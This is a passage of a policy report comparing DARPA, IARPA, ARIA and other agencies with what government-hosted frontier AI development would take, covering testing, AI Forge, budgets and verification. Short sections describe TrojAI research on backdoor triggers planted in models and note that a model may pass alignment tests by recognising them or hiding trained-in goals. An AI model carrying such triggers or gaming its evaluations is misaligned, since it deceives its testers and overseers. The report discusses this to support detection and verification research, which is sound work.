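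The center also stopped publishing most of its test results. In June, Senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote to two White House officials about reports that it had been ordered to stop. Secrecy can be justified for some results, since a detailed account of how a model helped with a cyberattack could be useful to an attacker. The center still published some work. NIST's website carries its assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that came out in mid-June, and in November the center asked for comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), draft guidance about measuring "uplift", the extra help that a model gives its user. But if the center can publish its findings about Chinese models and not about American ones, outsiders will have trouble trusting its comparisons.

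By November the center's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, two former officials told the Associated Press. Supporters of the change think it could bring the center more attention and money. The Defense Innovation Unit's history suggests they may be right, because that unit did better when it had a senior patron. Critics worry that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. This is a bigger danger for a testing body than for an agency that buys drones, because test results are of little use if nobody believes them.

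### From testing to training

Testing a frontier model takes skill. The Institute for Progress describes staff who design the tests, try different tools and instructions to bring out a model's full ability, and read hundreds of pages of its reasoning to check whether it solved a problem by brute force or failed only because the question was flawed. But these staff test a model that its developer has already trained.

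The budgets reflect this difference. In the $84 million estimate for the American center, computing power costs about $6 million a year, or 8 percent of its spending on staff and overheads. That may be too little. In July 2026 the UK institute warned that cheap tests can underestimate a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" (MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026)). Even ten times as much, about $60 million a year, would be small beside the billions of dollars that companies spend on training clusters.

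The UK institute can use more computing power than the estimated sum would buy. It has priority access to a public program worth more than £1.5 billion, which it shares with other researchers. The program's largest machine in 2025, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 specialized chips, compared with about 200,000 in xAI's Memphis cluster that year. Isambard-AI suits the institute's experiments on open-weight models, which anyone may download and modify, but it is far too small to train a rival to the best commercial models.

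The institute's staff could still be useful to a government that wanted to host frontier AI development. Some of them have worked on frontier models at companies, and they know how to find faults in a model and change its behavior. They might form the core of a larger team, much as the effort to repair HealthCare.gov led to the Digital Service. The government would then have to hire several times as many people, including specialists in running very large clusters, since a testing body needs few of them.

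If the institute began to train its own frontier model, it might also lose the access that attracted its researchers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google let the British government examine unreleased models partly because it does not sell a competing one, so they would have a reason to show the institute less. A government that wanted to test companies' models and train its own would probably need to put the two teams in separate organizations and convince the companies that no information passed between them.

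## What ARPA agencies have funded in artificial intelligence

DARPA has paid outside researchers to work on AI since 1962, and its grants built several of the leading university laboratories. Its most ambitious AI program, which cost about $1 billion between 1983 and 1993, helped produce faster computers but not the intelligent machines that officials promised. Private companies now lead the field, and AI Forge, which DARPA launched in June 2026, relies on them for models and computing power.

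### The university centers of the 1960s

J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist, created ARPA's Information Processing Techniques Office in 1962. Most programmers at the time handed their work to an operator and waited hours for the result. Roland and Shiman (2002), in *Strategic Computing*, describe Licklider as a crusader who wanted computers to become everyday tools that extended what people could do.

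Licklider and his successors concentrated the agency's money on a few institutions. In 1963 MIT used a grant of about $2 million to start Project MAC, which let many people use one computer at the same time. Its AI researchers later formed their own laboratory, and the two groups merged again in 2003 into what is now MIT's main computer science laboratory. The agency also supported AI research at Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and the Stanford Research Institute, where a team built Shakey, a wheeled robot that could plan its own route through a set of rooms. Route-finding software still uses A*, the search method the team invented for Shakey.

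The agency kept renewing these broad grants, so the laboratories could keep experienced staff and train students for decades while officials in Washington came and went.

From 1971 to 1976, the agency paid several teams to build systems that could understand connected speech with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. Carnegie Mellon's Harpy handled 1,011 words, but it ran too slowly for practical use, and the agency declined to fund a second round.

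### Strategic Computing, 1983 to 1993

In October 1983 DARPA published *Strategic Computing*, a plan to create a new generation of "machine intelligence technology". The plan treated building an intelligent machine as one large engineering problem, in which DARPA would develop the machine's parts together and then connect them.

Robert Kahn, who ran the Information Processing Techniques Office, pictured the parts as a pyramid. Shared services formed the bottom, including one that manufactured chips cheaply for university researchers by putting many designs on the same silicon wafer. Better chips would go into new kinds of computers, which would run new AI software, and the software would produce machine intelligence at the top. According to Roland and Shiman, the finished machines were supposed to run ten billion instructions per second and to see, hear, speak and think like a human.

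Kahn thought research was too unpredictable to schedule and wanted to follow whatever looked promising, but Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, had to get the money from Congress. According to Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, Cooper reasoned that a "technology base" meant little to people outside computing, who would ask what new weapons it would give a commander. He therefore insisted on three military products with deadlines. The Army would get a self-driving vehicle, the Air Force a software assistant for fighter pilots, and the Navy a system to help commanders manage a battle.

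The pitch worked, helped by President Reagan's defense buildup and by alarm in Congress over the Fifth Generation project, a Japanese government program to build intelligent computers. But the published plan included Kahn's pyramid and Cooper's timetable without settling what to do if the research fell behind schedule. Kahn, Cooper and Lynn Conway, the computer scientist who had written the plan, all left DARPA in 1985.

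Their successors kept changing the plan. Roland and Shiman count at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme on the program, none of which lasted long. One manager wanted a single contractor to fit the AI components together, but left before the arrangement was ready. The next director of his office disliked the idea and spent much of his two years trying to recover money lost to budget cuts. The director after that thought nobody could direct the development of a technology this complex, and preferred to back whatever was already succeeding. DARPA itself had seven directors, one of them acting, during the program's ten years.

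Changing program managers did little visible harm at ARPA-E, where projects are short and independent. Strategic Computing was a ten-year plan whose parts had to fit together, so turnover probably did more damage there. A frontier AI project would have the same problem if its leaders changed as often.

### Where the parts failed to connect

The AI software was the first serious problem. DARPA had invested heavily in expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists, and Cooper's three military products depended on them. A simple rule might be "if the engine is hot and the oil pressure is low, suspect a leak". DARPA hoped for a general system it could adapt to many jobs. But such a system needs a vast amount of common-sense knowledge that specialists never think to mention, and DARPA stopped putting more money into expert systems in the late 1980s.

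The computers turned out better. Stephen Squires, who rose from program manager to run the hardware side, backed machines that split a problem among thousands of processors working at once. Many experts doubted this approach had a future. DARPA funded a start-up called Thinking Machines, whose Connection Machine had up to 65,536 simple processors, and a rival design by Intel. It also bought the finished machines and gave them to its researchers. Roland and Shiman credit Squires with helping convince a skeptical industry.

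However, the AI software of the time mostly reasoned in steps that each depended on the one before, so splitting the work among thousands of processors gained very little. The new computers were much better suited to scientific problems such as simulating the weather, and Squires began to pursue speed for its own sake, aiming for a trillion operations per second by 1996. In 1991 DARPA split the office into separate software and hardware offices. Much of the work continued under a government-wide program called high performance computing, for which the White House requested $638 million in fiscal year 1992.

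Squires's methods also drew complaints of favoritism. Thinking Machines and Intel had about two-thirds of the commercial market for these computers, and in May 1993 GAO confirmed that DARPA had made no major purchases of new machines from their rivals. GAO also thought DARPA had neglected software. Strategic Computing officially ended on June 30, 1993, though Roland and Shiman write that "only the accountants noticed." Squires lost his job in August, and Thinking Machines filed for bankruptcy a year later.

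### Whether it was a failure

Roland and Shiman put the program's final cost at $1,000,417,775.68. They conclude that it had some remarkable technical successes but never achieved machine intelligence, because DARPA failed to connect the parts.

Roland and Shiman's evidence is good but incomplete. DARPA commissioned their history and then withdrew its support, partly because a favorable book would look like a whitewash and an unfavorable one would help the agency's enemies. They never got full access to the files, and they found better documents in former employees' attics and garages. They also waited eight months for DARPA and its intermediaries to settle their contract, and came to think that DARPA stays lean by having "contracted out its bureaucratization to other institutions", which qualifies the praise it gets for avoiding red tape.

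John Alic, who reviewed the book in *Computer technology* (Issues in Science and Technology), thinks it would be misleading to call the program a failure, because its goals had to shift as researchers learned more and military technology can take 15 or 20 years to reach the field. He also says the book missed a constraint on DARPA. The Pentagon had given another program a near-monopoly on silicon chip research, and most observers thought this was why DARPA worked on gallium arsenide chips. DARPA was evidently less free to choose its own approach than its reputation suggests.

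Alic concedes that civilian benefits were few by 2003. About 90 percent of Thinking Machines' parallel computers had gone to federal agencies or defense contractors, so the government had created much of the demand. DART was a better result. This planning software helped the military move troops and equipment during the Gulf War. DARPA later said that savings from DART alone had repaid thirty years of its spending on AI, though such savings are hard to verify.

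Another review, Bowen's *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, contrasts the program's spending on AI with the World Wide Web, which Tim Berners-Lee developed with almost no financial support. The comparison is a little unfair to DARPA, because the Web runs on the internet, which DARPA's earlier grants had helped create. But it does suggest DARPA might have gained more by spending some of the money on networks.

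The management troubles may not have decided the outcome. *ARPA and SCI*, a later review of the book, argues that many of the goals were premature, and the growth of computing power since then supports this. Nvidia's H100, a standard chip for training AI in 2023, can do nearly a quadrillion simple calculations per second. That is roughly 100,000 times the speed DARPA wanted from a whole machine, though the two measures aren't strictly comparable. Better coordination in the 1980s could not have supplied that much computing power.

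Squires's bet on parallel computing also looks better now than it did in 1993. Modern AI models learn through huge numbers of calculations that chips can do simultaneously, whereas the expert systems DARPA supported reasoned step by step. However, Strategic Computing deserves only part of the credit, because the chips that companies now use descend largely from graphics processors for video games.

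### Prizes for driverless vehicles

In its first public demonstration, in 1985, Strategic Computing's self-driving vehicle followed a road for about a kilometer at walking pace. DARPA abandoned it a few years later, but Carnegie Mellon continued to work on driverless vehicles. In 2004 DARPA tried again with a race, paying for results instead of research plans.

| Year | Course | First prize | Result |
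|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 142 miles of desert | $1 million | Nobody finished; the best vehicle went just over 7 miles |
| 2005 | 132 miles of desert | $2 million | Five vehicles finished; Stanford won |
| 2007 | About 60 miles of streets on a closed air base, with traffic | $2 million | Six vehicles finished; Carnegie Mellon won |

DARPA's three races for driverless vehicles cost it $5.5 million in prizes, plus the expense of running them and grants to some teams in 2007. The teams also spent a lot of their own and their sponsors' money, which is one reason prizes appeal to agencies. Google hired several of the leading competitors when it started its self-driving car project in 2009. That project became Waymo, which now runs driverless taxis.

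The winners, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, were two of the universities the agency had supported since the 1960s. The prizes worked quickly partly because their laboratories already existed.

### The $2 billion campaign and the AI Cyber Challenge

In September 2018 DARPA announced AI Next, a plan to spend more than $2 billion over several years on new and existing AI programs. DARPA described two earlier waves of AI, the first based on hand-written rules, as in expert systems, and the second on learning from large amounts of data. It wanted to bring about a third, in which machines would adapt to new situations and explain their decisions.

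Companies got much further with the second wave than DARPA's account had suggested. Less than two years after the announcement, OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model trained on a large share of the public internet. Much of its improvement over earlier versions came from being larger and training on more data. DARPA was right that such systems would be hard to explain and sometimes unreliable, and it was still funding work on both problems in 2026. But it spread its $2 billion over many programs and did not play a leading part in the most important AI development of those years.

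In the AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to August 2025, DARPA accepted that the companies were ahead in AI and built on their work. It ran the contest with ARPA-H, the health agency, and awarded $29.5 million in prizes to teams whose software could find and repair security flaws without human help. In the final, the organizers planted 70 flaws in widely used open-source programs. The seven finalists' systems found 54 of them and fixed 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and supplied fixes for 11. The average task cost about $152. A team led by Georgia Tech won the first prize of $4 million.

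Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each gave the finalists $350,000 worth of access to their models, so DARPA did not need to train its own model. The teams released their systems for others to use. The competition is probably the best recent example of what an ARPA agency can do with frontier AI. But DARPA chose a task that can be scored automatically, and many government problems don't have such a clear test of success.

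### AI security at IARPA and ARIA

IARPA's TrojAI program, which began in 2019, funded research on detecting hidden triggers in AI models. Somebody who tampers with a model's training data could make the model read a stop sign as a speed limit sign whenever the sign has a small yellow sticker on it. The model would otherwise behave normally, so ordinary tests would probably miss the problem. NIST gave research teams batches of clean and sabotaged models and scored how well each team's software told the two apart. This allowed a fair comparison between teams, but a detector that catches NIST's triggers may still miss one designed by a hostile intelligence service.

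Britain's ARIA has set aside £59 million for Safeguarded AI, a program whose researchers want to give some AI systems mathematical safety guarantees. For an AI that helps run an electricity grid, they would first write a mathematical model of the grid and define which outcomes count as dangerous. The AI would then propose a plan, and separate software would accept it only with a proof that the risk of those outcomes stayed below an agreed limit. The guarantee would be only as reliable as the model of the grid, and nobody knows how to write such a model for most of what people ask a chatbot to do.

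### AI Forge

In May 2026 DARPA renamed its Information Innovation Office the Information Processing Techniques Office, reviving the name of Licklider's office. Its director, Patrick Lincoln, said the name reflected a focus on "first principles" (DARPA, 2026). DefenseScoop's *Why DARPA just renamed and reshaped 2 key technology offices* adds that under the second Trump administration the agency is also trying to get AI into military use faster, which was not Licklider's priority.

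Twelve days later the office launched AI Forge with the National Science Foundation. They work closely with the government's model-testing body, formerly called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The White House had asked for such a program in its July 2025 AI Action Plan.

DARPA's premise is that companies neglect some problems that matter to the military because solving them brings no quick profit. In January 2026 the sponsors held a workshop with eight frontier AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 military and intelligence agencies. The result was a list of 15 research challenges, published in DARPA's *AI Forge*. There are five under each of three themes:

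- Interpretability: making an AI system's behavior and decisions understandable to people.
- Control: making sure a system reliably does what its operators intend.
- Adversarial robustness: keeping a system working properly when somebody attacks it.

The sponsors plan to revise the list every six months. Universities will lead the research, using frontier companies' "massive, high-capability models and compute," as program manager Matthew Marge described them in DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026). Marge said the universities also train future talent.

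A forum of universities, companies and government agencies is supposed to bring these groups together. Riverside Research, a nonprofit, administers it. GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, on the forum's website, explains how a university gets money:

1. It joins the forum and waits for Riverside to publish a call.
2. It submits one proposal of up to five pages, on one of the challenges.
3. The forum's Governing Council chooses some teams to present at a "Pitch Day", then picks the winners.
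4. Riverside negotiates a subcontract with each winner.
5. The team has 12 months to do the work and demonstrate the results to the council.

In an ordinary DARPA program, the program manager chooses the teams. A council with many sponsors may prefer safer projects, though it should also make it more likely that some agency will want the results.

In *AI Forge Program* (2026), a notice to universities, DARPA expected to make several awards a year of $750,000 to $3 million or more. The first call capped each award at $1.5 million, not counting computing power. Ten awards at that level would cost $15 million, less than a tenth of the $200 million ceiling in the Pentagon's agreement with each of the four frontier companies.

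The principal researchers must be US citizens or permanent residents, and teams are expected to release their work under permissive open-source licenses. Any company can then use the results without negotiating for them, and so can foreign rivals. National laboratory staff may not take part, although they can in the Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's much larger AI project.

DARPA gave universities three weeks to describe their abilities and received nearly 130 responses. By late August the AI Forge forum's website listed 129 institutions but no active projects. The first call had closed, and the dates of the next had not been announced, according to GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum*. In late October DARPA's program page listed no awards and still described the forum as something the program would establish. The page may have been out of date, but AI Forge had no published results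 by then.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all employ researchers on interpretability and control, because customers also want AI they can understand and trust. DARPA's claim that companies neglect these subjects is therefore only partly right. The claim is stronger for problems specific to the military, such as an enemy who keeps probing a system during a war.

Letting companies help choose the research questions helps because they know where their models fail and are more likely to use research they asked for. But they have little reason to propose questions whose answers could delay a product or embarrass them. The agencies at the workshop could push for those questions if their own staff understood the technology well enough to think of them.

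### Who owns the computers

In the 1980s DARPA could supply the scarcest resource in AI research by buying some of the world's most advanced computers and giving them to a university. For AI Forge, it will instead arrange for researchers to use frontier models and computing power through the cloud.

DARPA's grants are still large by academic standards. The University of Maryland's *UMD Researchers Part of Team Receiving $1.8M DARPA Award* describes one that pays three professors at two universities to develop tests of how reliable and secure language models are. $1.8 million is a useful amount for developing tests, which anyone can then run on each new model.

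DARPA also still funds work to make AI more capable. NYU Tandon's *NYU to Participate in Federal Effort to Build AI Collaborator for Mathematics* reports that 13 teams joined the first group in a DARPA program to build an AI partner for mathematicians. OpenAI and Google DeepMind are also working on mathematics, with much more computing power. DARPA's teams will probably contribute more by building tools that work with any company's model than by trying to train a better model.

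This research depends on companies, which can withdraw a model or replace it halfway through a 12-month project, leaving the team with results about a system that few people still use. Some interpretability research also requires access to a model's internal calculations, which companies seldom give outsiders. In its published answers to universities, the forum promises cloud access but doesn't specify how much of a model's inner workings researchers will be able to see.

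Open-weight models avoid both problems, since a university can keep a copy and examine every part of it. But the best of them are some months behind the leading commercial models, and a flaw found in an open-weight model may not exist in a commercial one. To study the most capable models as closely, DARPA would have to persuade their owners to give researchers the same access, and it has little to bargain with in a $1.5 million project.

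## Frontier AI development measured against the ARPA model

AI Forge pays universities to study frontier models and leaves the training to companies. That is probably the right division of labor for an ARPA agency. The ARPA model works best on promising technologies that few people have explored, while frontier training extends an approach that private investors already finance on a huge scale. Several related problems suit the ARPA model better, especially verification, which means checking what an AI developer has done without taking its word for it.

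Cost is a separate obstacle. DARPA's budget for fiscal year 2026 would have covered about five weeks of OpenAI's recent losses. Congress could appropriate more money, but an agency could buy computers much sooner than it could hire a team that knew how to use them.

### Which problems suit an ARPA agency

Azoulay and colleagues name three conditions that a problem should meet:

- It has a clear mission, with goals and intermediate targets that people can measure.
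- The technology exists but is still near the start of its improvement.
- Something in the market keeps companies from developing the technology or getting it into use.

The ARPA model needs a mission, which rules out basic research such as high-energy physics that has no practical goal. Even an inspiring goal may be too vague. The BRAIN Initiative, a federal research program, set out to revolutionize scientists' understanding of the human brain, but nobody has a practical way to measure that understanding. ARPA-E set a target of $100 per kilowatt-hour for grid batteries, so a program manager could see whether a team was getting closer.

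The condition about early technology rests on the "S-curve", a graph of a technology's performance against the effort people have put into it. Extra effort brings little improvement at the bottom, the most in the steep middle, and less again near the top. Azoulay and colleagues think the ARPA model works best near the bottom and call it a poor fit for extending an existing approach.

They illustrate the market condition by comparing energy with medicine. A new energy technology may need an expensive demonstration plant, and it usually has to compete with established suppliers from its first sale. A drug start-up has a known route to market because it can take its product through early trials and then sell itself to a large company. In defense, companies invest too little because everyone benefits from national security whether they pay for it or not, and secrecy rules can stop a company from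 selling a military invention to other customers.

These conditions are a sensible guide, but nobody has tested whether programs that meet them do better. Strategic Computing met them fairly well in 1983. It had specific machines to build, a young technology and hardly any commercial market for parallel computers, yet it never produced machine intelligence.

DARPA has also supported established technologies. In 1987, when American chipmakers were planning to buy most of their equipment from Japanese suppliers, 14 of them formed a nonprofit called SEMATECH to improve chip manufacturing at home. The government matched the companies' money with $100 million a year for five years through DARPA. So Congress could make a similar exception for frontier AI if it decided the technology was important enough. But the government funded SEMATECH without hosting the work, since the companies owned the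 factories and employed the engineers.

### Training frontier models

Frontier training seems to meet the measurement condition easily. Developers score their models on thousands of test questions and use small training runs to help predict the gains from a larger one. A program manager could set a target such as a 90% success rate on software tasks that take a skilled person a week.

The mission is less clear. "Train the most capable general model" has no end point, and a test that separates good models from bad ones this year may be too easy next year. A narrower aim, such as a model that can summarize intercepted messages in fifty languages, would be easier to judge. But the government could probably achieve that by adapting a company's model, which would cost far less than training its own.

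Frontier training fits the ARPA model less well when judged by its place on the S-curve. Today's leading models are based on the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017. Companies have since improved it with more data, more computing power and better training methods, and few technologies have received so much effort in so short a time. The models are still getting better quickly, so the technology is not yet near the top of its curve. But companies have the most reason to invest in the steep middle section, so a government program that started there would mostly repeat their work with less money.

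The market condition is more debatable. The Next Web reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had taken in $10 billion in the third quarter and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. The revenue suggests that a frontier developer has no trouble finding customers, and investors' willingness to cover losses of this size is evidence that private money is plentiful for now. One could still argue that the market is not really supporting frontier AI, since development depends on investors who may lose patience. If they did, the government might have a good reason to step in.

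A better argument for government training is that companies neglect some things the public needs. A company may spend too little on safety because an accident would also hurt people who are not its customers. It may refuse the military's terms, as Anthropic did. A few companies may also gain too much power. These serious concerns are about who controls the technology and how carefully they build it. An ARPA agency would not remove them by paying for more training, because its performers keep most of the control. The government might still host frontier AI for these reasons, but it would need a different kind of organization.

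### Verification

Verifying compliance with AI agreements seems to fit the ARPA model best. If the United States and China agreed to limit their largest training runs, each would want proof that the other was complying, but neither would let foreign inspectors copy its models. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they are working on. The developer would keep records of the training run, and inspectors would check that the training described in those records could have produced the snapshots.

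Researchers have built little of the technology for detecting hidden AI training runs, so it is still at an early stage. An agency could measure progress by paying one team to hide a training run and another to find it, then counting the missed runs and false alarms. Companies have little reason to pay for such tools until a law or treaty requires them.

The lack of a customer is also the main objection, because good research could go unused for years. ARPA accepted a similar risk with nuclear weapons. In 1959 it began Project Vela, which developed seismic instruments and satellites to detect nuclear explosions. The first Vela satellites went into orbit in October 1963, a week after a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water took effect. The research made cheating on the treaty harder, though it could not create the political will for it.

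AI would be harder to monitor than nuclear testing. Instruments can detect a nuclear explosion from far away, but a forbidden training run may look from outside like any other work in a data center. An ARPA program would have to find out whether inspectors can tell the difference, and it could do that before diplomats reached an agreement.

### Alignment, security and new architectures

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, including when nobody is checking. The field has few settled methods, and a company that paid to develop a good one would capture only part of the value, because everyone would benefit from it. For both reasons, alignment is a promising subject for an ARPA-style agency.

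Progress on alignment is hard to measure. A model may behave well in a test because it has good goals or because it has recognized the test, and researchers often cannot tell which. "Solve alignment" would therefore be as poor a program goal as "understand the brain". A program manager could set a narrower task, such as finding hidden goals that have been trained into some models, and score teams on how many they find. But as with the hidden triggers in IARPA's TrojAI program, a method that finds planted goals may still miss others, such as those that developed by accident.

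The main task in model security is to keep thieves from copying the weights. Most of the work is familiar, such as limiting who can log in, monitoring the network and vetting staff. Companies already have strong commercial reasons to do this, and an ARPA agency would add little. However, some of the harm from a theft would fall on the country rather than the company, so companies may not protect their weights well enough to stop a foreign intelligence service.

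An ARPA agency could contribute more by funding new hardware. For example, it could ask for a chip that keeps a model's weights encrypted everywhere except inside the processor and loses no more than 2 percent of its speed. It could then hire attackers to try to steal a dummy model. The cap on lost speed would matter because data center owners are unlikely to buy a secure chip that is 20 percent slower.

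New architectures that might replace the transformer are at an early stage, like the parallel computers that DARPA backed in the 1980s when many experts doubted them. A company that can improve its products by scaling up a working design has less reason to risk a large training run on an unproven one. A program manager could also give researchers a practical goal, such as building a model that matches a current one on a hundredth of the electricity, so that the new model could run on a drone with no connection to a data center.

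But the leading companies also look for new designs, and their researchers have far more computing power to test them. Many ideas that improve small models don't improve large ones. DARPA describes its programs as research to establish "proof of concept", but in this field a proof on a small model might not convince anyone. An agency could fund dozens of small experiments and ask a company to try the best few at full scale, but the company would then have considerable power over which ideas survived.

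### The agencies' budgets and the cost of frontier AI

DARPA received $4.322 billion for fiscal year 2026, and the president requested $5.039 billion for 2027. The agency has roughly 100 program managers, so the 2026 budget comes to about $43 million per manager, and the request would raise that to about $50 million. Each manager has somewhat less than that to spend because the agency also pays for its staff and offices.

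OpenAI's loss in one quarter was about 2.5 times DARPA's annual budget. The loss averaged $118 million a day, so one program manager's share of DARPA's budget for a year would have covered about nine hours of it.

The comparison is imperfect. OpenAI's costs include running its models for a very large number of customers, which a government host would not have to do on the same scale. But OpenAI's loss is net of $10 billion in revenue, and a government host would probably have little revenue.

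Research costs alone make a fairer comparison. Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in the industry, estimated in *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments* (2025) that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and training in 2024, more than DARPA's whole budget for 2026. Most of that money paid for experiments and other research rather than the final training runs of models that OpenAI released, so a government that budgeted only for the final run would badly underestimate the cost.

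The final runs are expensive too. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), Ben Cottier and colleagues estimated that the cost of the most expensive runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. They projected that the largest would cost more than $1 billion by 2027, including staff, chips and electricity.

| Item | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| ARPA-E budget | $460 million | Fiscal year 2024 |
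| IARPA budget | Secret | |
| Defense Innovation Unit funding | $983 million | Fiscal year 2024 |
| DARPA budget | $4.322 billion | Fiscal year 2026 |
| One of the largest training runs | More than $1 billion | Projected for 2027 |
| OpenAI's computing power for research and training | About $5 billion | 2024 |
| OpenAI's adjusted operating loss | $10.9 billion | Third quarter of 2026 |
| Meta's Hyperion data center, buildings and long-lived equipment | About $27 billion | Total, announced in 2025 |

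The agencies' budgets for 2027 were still undecided in early December 2026. The House Appropriations Committee's *Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* (2026) would provide $1.1 billion for the Defense Innovation Unit and $5.1 billion for DARPA, slightly more than the president asked for.

The buildings at Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana, with their power, cooling and network connections, cost $27 billion, not including the chips Meta also has to buy. That is more than six times DARPA's 2026 budget.

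Companies do not regularly publish the size of their research teams, but their technical papers give some idea. Google's 2025 report on its Gemini 2.5 models lists more than 3,000 authors. Many probably worked on only a small part of the project, so a host could manage with fewer people. Even several hundred would be several times the number of program managers at DARPA.

### Two kinds of work

Even with a larger budget, DARPA would still be organized for a job other than frontier AI development. The table compares a typical ARPA program with what a frontier developer has to do.

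| | ARPA program | Frontier AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Projects often last three years and then end | Each model leads to the next, with no planned end |
| Researchers | Outside performers' employees | A permanent team |
| Approaches | Several rival teams | Most of the computing power for a final run goes to one model |
| Computing power | Performers use their own or borrow some | A very large cluster, owned or reserved for months |
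| Result | A proof of concept for somebody else to develop | A model that runs day and night |
| Security | Performers typically have no military clearance | Anyone who can copy the weights is a serious risk |

Three years is a long time in this field. A team that took from January 2024 to January 2027 to match the best model available when it started would have produced something hardly anyone wanted. A program manager could instead tell the team to match the best model available at the end, but nobody could have known in 2024 how much computing power that would take.

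An ARPA agency can usually afford several rival teams in case one approach fails. But ten rival training runs at $1 billion each would cost $10 billion, about twice DARPA's request for 2027. Splitting $1 billion among ten teams would give each $100 million, too little for a frontier model. The government would probably have to choose one team and one main design.

DARPA also relies on "transition partners" to turn a successful idea into a product or a military system when a program ends. A partner that took over a frontier model would need a large cluster and engineers able to run and improve the model. At present, nearly all organizations with both are AI companies, so DARPA might pay for a model and then have to hand it to the companies it had meant to do without.

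Security differs as well. Azoulay and colleagues note that the teams DARPA funds usually do not have military clearances, although program managers can use sensitive information to decide what to fund. This lets researchers at many universities take part, and a thief who broke into one laboratory would get only one piece of the program. A frontier developer keeps most of the value of its work in a single file of model weights. Open discussion among rival teams helps an ARPA program, but in frontier development it would give a spy more people to approach.

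### The $54.6 billion request

The Pentagon could fit frontier AI into its budget if its leaders and Congress agreed. The Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026) lists $210 billion in spending on research, development and testing for fiscal year 2026. An AI host that cost $10 billion a year would use less than 5 percent of that.

The Pentagon has already requested much more than $10 billion for a small, new organization. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group replaced Replicator, an earlier effort to field thousands of cheap drones. Trimble reports in *Debrief* that the group started in late 2025 with $225 million and that the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for it for fiscal year 2027. The request is more than 240 times the group's starting budget and nearly 13 times DARPA's budget.

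Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) reports that most of the request depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain budget bills by a simple majority. The Department of War's proposal for the reconciliation bill listed $53.6 billion for "Drone Dominance", which is probably largely the same money. About $16.9 billion of it would buy drones and other uncrewed vehicles, $14.4 billion would pay for defenses against enemy drones, and $13.5 billion would go to logistics. Only $4.5 billion, about 8 percent, would fund software and testing to help the machines work together.

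Congress had enacted none of this by December 3, 2026. A stopgap law was holding the Pentagon's spending at existing levels through December 11 (Hadley, 2026, *Congress Passes Short-Term Funding, Putting DOD's $1.5T Budget on Hold*). The $350 billion reconciliation bill had uncertain support even among Republicans in mid-November, and *Trump Renews Call for $350 Billion Defense Package* (Rainey, 2026) described the full request as a long shot. Supporters also had little time left, because Democrats had won the House and would take control on January 3.

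The committees that write the annual budget proposed far less than the Pentagon requested. The House bill would give the group $1 billion. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* would add $3 billion, spread across the military services. Even if the final law included both amounts, the total would be about 7 percent of the request.

Neither bill was close to becoming law. Senator Mike Rounds, who sits on the Senate committee, expected another stopgap lasting until February or March (Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). Leaders were negotiating a package that would combine a stopgap with the annual defense policy bill, but the size of the full-year defense budget remained unsettled (Rosenberg and Rainey (2026), in *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*), so DARPA's proposed increase also had to wait.

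The request is therefore good evidence that a determined defense secretary can ask for an enormous sum for an organization only months old, but not that Congress will provide it. It is also easier to persuade Congress to fund drones than AI research, because lawmakers can count how many drones the money will buy.

### What money would fix

The Pentagon's reconciliation proposal also included $46 billion for "Sovereign AI Infrastructure", more than ten times DARPA's 2026 budget. The money would pay for government-owned and some contractor-owned computers, a "strategic training core", and smaller computing centers near military commands and in the field. Congress had not enacted this funding either. With it, the Pentagon might be able to buy a cluster large enough for serious training, although it wants to spread the money over many other uses.

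Computing power is the problem that money solves most directly. The government could order chips, pay for a data center and hire a company to operate it. It would still have to wait for construction and electricity, as companies do. It could also fund several rival teams if Congress were willing to finance more than one frontier training run. Money could close the pay gap too, if Congress also raised the legal limits on salaries.

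A large appropriation would not quickly produce an experienced team, because the citizenship rule and the wait for security clearances would remain. Even if a new team hired people who had worked on very large training runs, it would have to learn to work together on one, and would probably waste some expensive computing time while it learned.

Money from a one-time bill can also be slow to spend. The Senate Appropriations Committee complained that almost a year after Congress passed the 2025 reconciliation law, the Pentagon had committed only about half of its share of the money to contracts and other purchases. Some of that delay may be reasonable, since rushed buyers can make bad deals. But a frontier AI developer that took a year to commit half its budget would fall behind.

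The committee also warned that stopgap laws do not extend programs funded through reconciliation. If a government AI laboratory received $20 billion through reconciliation and Congress then failed to agree on the next annual budget, a stopgap would continue DARPA's ordinary funding but add nothing to the laboratory's remaining money. The military operated under a stopgap for all of fiscal year 2025.

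A laboratory could survive one bad budget year by saving some of its money, but its researchers might leave rather than risk a second. To keep them, Congress would have to fund the laboratory through the regular budget every year, including years when a private company had the better model.

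## Contractor-run laboratories and proposed government AI projects

Congress funds large laboratories every year, and expert teams stay together in them for decades. The Energy Department has 17 national laboratories, and private contractors run 16 of them, so the scientists who design nuclear weapons at Los Alamos are not civil servants. A government that wanted to host frontier AI development would probably use the same structure. The department has begun to sponsor a large language model for science, but a start-up is training it.

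### How a contractor-run laboratory works

Contractor-run laboratories originated in the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the atomic bomb. The Army directed the work, but the University of California ran Los Alamos, and the chemical company DuPont built and ran the plutonium plant in Washington State for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. These institutions already knew how to recruit scientists and build factories, which the Army did not have time to learn.

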